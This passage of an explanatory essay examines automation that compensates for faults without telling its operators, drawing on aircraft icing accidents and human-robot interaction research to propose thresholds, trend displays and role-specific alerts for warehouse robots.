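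When this began, holding the wings level took 60 pounds (27 kg) of force on the control wheel, according to NTSB (2022). The crew partly recovered, but the nose came up, the airflow separated again and the aircraft rolled a second time.

The ice built up while the autopilot was flying, but the NTSB describes a sudden reversal of the forces on the aileron, not a roll that the autopilot had been resisting for minutes. A display of the autopilot's steering corrections, which could have warned the China Airlines crew, might therefore have shown nothing unusual here. The small increases in drag were a better clue. The autopilot raised the nose without alerting the crew, a routine correction that became dangerous because of ice it could not detect.

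The French agency BEA (2022) concluded that the airline and its crews had received warnings that, in severe icing, the autopilot might disconnect and the aircraft might roll. The NTSB, however, considered the manufacturer's information too vague for a crew to recognise the danger or prepare for it.

American regulators afterwards restricted the use of both autopilot and flaps in icing. The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* explains that an autopilot "may mask tactile cues" that the aircraft is handling differently. Pilots of aircraft with similar controls and deicing boots must not use the autopilot when they see signs of severe icing. They must also hold the control wheel firmly as they switch the autopilot off, in case it has been counteracting a force on the wheel.

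### When automation surprises its operators

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots whose automation did things they had not expected, which became known as automation surprises. Experienced pilots could handle the equipment in routine flight, but they had gaps in their knowledge of its modes that showed up mainly in unusual or urgent situations.

Sarter and Woods found that these surprises arise when automation acts without a new instruction, its operators don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A warehouse robot that changes its route because of a doubtful reading can meet all of these conditions. The people beside it are at a greater disadvantage than pilots, because most have no training in its modes and no display to check.

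### Speed, path and surprise

A robot near people mostly compensates by changing its speed or route. Haney, Ammons and Choi studied both in *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026). They varied a mobile robot's speed, path and shelf height while participants did a simulated loading and unloading task with it. They measured how safe participants felt, how much participants trusted the robot, their mental workload, where they positioned themselves around the robot and how well they did the task.

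Speed and path affected participants most, and shelf height made little difference. These results are relevant to silent compensation because a robot that corrects for a fault usually changes its speed or path. However, the experiment only compared speeds and paths, and did not test whether notifying people of a change altered its effect.

The same researchers had earlier tested a robot arm in virtual reality with 56 people. *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that surprise and fear rose significantly with the arm's speed. Surprise can make people move suddenly, and Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025) point out that this may raise the risk of a collision or make the impact harder. They add that people who feel unsafe may be more easily distracted.

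Route changes seem to unsettle people too. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022), 48 people worked with a robot arm that either followed a fixed path or continuously replanned its path. The fixed path could reduce productivity, but people felt safer with it, at least when the arm did not also adjust its speed to their heart rate.

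That adjustment slowed the arm further to reassure people, but it reduced productivity without making them feel safer. Perhaps people get little comfort from a slowdown they can't interpret, though the experiment did not test this. The arm was also bolted in place, so the result may not apply to a vehicle that can come round a corner.

People also adapt their movements. In *Human mobile robot interaction in the retail environment*, participants' walking paths varied more when a robot worked alongside them while they collected and sorted goods. Their paths hardly changed during inventory checks, perhaps because they mostly stood still and the robot steered around them. If so, people didn't notice the robot's corrections when they stood still, but those corrections could conflict with their own when they walked.

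### Motion, lights and arrows

A robot can show people what it is about to do by the way it moves. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which matches what people expect once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets them work out the goal early. Suppose a robot will turn left at a junction. The shortest path might keep it in the middle of the aisle until the last moment. Moving to the left side several metres earlier would make the turn more obvious but the trip slightly longer.

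Dragan and colleagues later tested this with people who worked beside a robot arm. When the arm moved legibly, people inferred sooner what it was reaching for and coordinated with it more smoothly. Legible motion is less suited to showing why a robot is moving as it does, because a robot that slows down gently looks the same whether it is about to turn, waiting for another robot or losing its scanner.

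Lights and displays can carry that extra information. Haney and Liang's *A Literature Review on Safety Perception and Trust during Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) found that signals projected on the floor, turn signals and devices that signal by touch may make robots easier to predict. ILIAD's floor arrow was one such signal, but it did not show whether the forklift's sensors were working normally.

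Fraune and Knepper caution that most research on robot motion was done in laboratories or public spaces, and that different factors may matter most in workplaces. A flashing arrow that helps a visitor in a corridor might irritate a worker who passes forty robots an hour.

None of these experiments compared the same slowdown or detour with and without a signal, so they provide only indirect evidence that unannounced changes make a robot harder to predict. That evidence is somewhat stronger for detours than for slowing, since people felt safer with a fixed path. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. A robot would approach a line on the floor, slowing by 20% in half the trials and turning on a light in half of those. Participants would press a button when they expected the robot to reach the line, and their timing errors would show whether the light helped.

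### A robot that slows by 20%

Suppose dirt is gradually weakening the signal of one robot's laser scanner. The software lowers the robot's top speed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s without reporting anything. The lower speed is a sensible precaution, but three people don't get information they could have used.

A nearby worker often pushes a cart across the aisle when the robot is 6 m away. At its usual speed, the robot needs 4 seconds to reach her, but with a dirty scanner it slows down and needs 5. The extra second protects her at first, but after a few weeks she may come to rely on it. If crossing takes her 4.5 seconds, she will be in the robot's way on the day after somebody cleans the scanner. The robot should still stop, but her routine now depends on a protective stop that was once a backup.

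She also doesn't learn that the scanner has become less reliable, so she has no reason to be more careful around this robot than around the others.

The supervisor sees only numbers. If a normal job takes two minutes of driving and one of loading, the slower robot takes three and a half minutes and completes about 17 jobs an hour instead of 20. In a fleet of 200 robots that handles 4,000 jobs an hour, the loss is less than 0.1%, which is too small to find in a daily total.

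If dust slows all 200 robots, the fleet loses about 570 jobs an hour, or 14%. The supervisor will notice the loss but may blame traffic, the staff or the season. She might then order more robots, which would add to the traffic, or press the technician to raise the speed limit, which would remove the protection. Norman borrows an example from a paper mill, where operators used to walk the floor and could smell, hear and feel the process. After they moved to a glass control room, they had to rely on meters. A supervisor who watches a fleet on a screen is in a similar position.

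**The maintenance technician** loses the most when a robot compensates without telling anyone. Suppose the scanner's signal falls by two percentage points a week, and the robot slows down at 70% of full strength and stops at 50%. A message at the slowdown would give the technician ten weeks to arrange a short cleaning. Without it, the technician first learns of the problem when the robot stops in an aisle, possibly at a busy time.

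A robot that slows without recording it also leaves the technician with no history to work from. Before the China Airlines accident, crews had written down each loss of thrust, so mechanics knew which engine to examine. They checked it and replaced parts, but did not cure the fault.

### The case against announcing every correction

Robots correct themselves constantly, and most of those corrections don't indicate a fault. If each of 200 robots adjusts its speed ten times an hour because of a doubtful reading, announcing every adjustment would produce 2,000 messages an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. The cry-wolf experiments suggest that a supervisor would soon mute the messages, and would then miss the few that did indicate a fault.

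Norman raised this objection himself. He considered overused alarms a good example of how not to inform people, particularly when each instrument has its own buzzer that sounds at a single threshold. He also warned that more feedback could be as irritating as a "back-seat driver" who questions every action. He wanted information that was continuous but unobtrusive, like the conversation of an experienced crew, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to design it.

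Announcements can also distract workers on the warehouse floor. A worker who looks at one robot's warning light may take her eyes off something more important, such as another robot. This is a strong argument against reporting each correction as it happens, but a much weaker one against reporting corrections that have grown or lasted unusually long, because those are rare.

### Thresholds and trends

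One solution is for a controller to report how much of its range it is using. A warning set at half the range would have sounded in the China Airlines cockpit by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain switched it off. That would have given him enough time to apply the rudder, provided he understood the warning.

Adding a minimum duration removes most of the unimportant messages. For example, fleet software could report a robot only if its average speed over an eight-hour shift is at least 10% below normal for the same routes. A robot that slows by 20% for two minutes in a cloud of dust lowers its shift average by less than 0.1% and triggers no message. The robot with the failing scanner averages 20% below normal and triggers a message after its first shift. Faults that grow within seconds, as in an aircraft, need a much shorter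 period.

The baseline chosen as "normal" affects which problems a system can detect. Norman suggested that an autopilot could report that it was compensating more than usual, or more than when the crew first engaged it. Comparing robots with each other can reveal one with a dirty scanner, but it misses dust that slows them all equally. Comparing each robot with its own first month catches both problems.

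Norman thought that any competent programmer could write software to monitor a specific correction, such as a turning control wheel, but that nobody could write software to recognise every unforeseen discrepancy. These comparisons partly avoid that difficulty because they can show that a robot is unusual without explaining why. They would still miss a fault that doesn't affect anything the software measures, as with the ice ridge behind the boots.

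A trend display plots the correction over time so that a technician can estimate when it will reach its limit. The estimate is accurate only if the trend continues. At 10:13:10, the China Airlines control wheel had turned 13° in about 30 seconds and was 2.9° from its limit. A straight-line estimate would have predicted that it would reach the limit in seven seconds, but it took 33. For a scanner that gets dirty over several months, an error of a few weeks would usually be acceptable.

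### Different messages for different people

The first officer in Norman's example tells the captain what the captain needs to know, but in a warehouse, the worker, the supervisor and the technician each need different information about the same robot.

| Recipient | Message | Form | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby worker | This robot is in a degraded mode | A steady light in a colour used for nothing else | As long as the mode lasts |
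| Supervisor | How many robots are running slowly, and where | A line in the shift summary, with an alert if several slow down in one place | Once a shift, or when a group appears |
| Technician | Which sensor is getting worse, and how fast | A work order with the trend attached | Once, when the correction passes its threshold |

For the robot with the failing scanner, this produces one light, one line and one work order. The worker doesn't need to know the signal strength, and the technician doesn't need to watch the robot drive past. After a repair, the light should stay on for a while or change in some obvious way, so that people used to the slower speed know the robot is faster again.

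A light may have drawbacks that only a trial would reveal. Workers might avoid the marked robot, which would be useful, or they might assume that every robot without a light is in perfect condition. That assumption would be dangerous near a robot that had not detected its own scanner's failure.

Designers can also limit how much a robot compensates. Norman suggested making automation either more intelligent or less, and the less intelligent option has some appeal here. If the controller corrected only most of the pull in the robot that pulls left, the robot would run slightly off centre and somebody might notice the wheel in the first weeks. Running off centre is acceptable in a wide aisle but not between two racks. A site could also limit how long a robot compensates, for example by letting it run at reduced speed for one shift and then sending it for inspection.

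The handover to a person needs its own design. When the attendant takes the joystick on day 45, the software could keep the 4.5° correction in place, show its size on the joystick's screen, and remove it gradually as the attendant steers.
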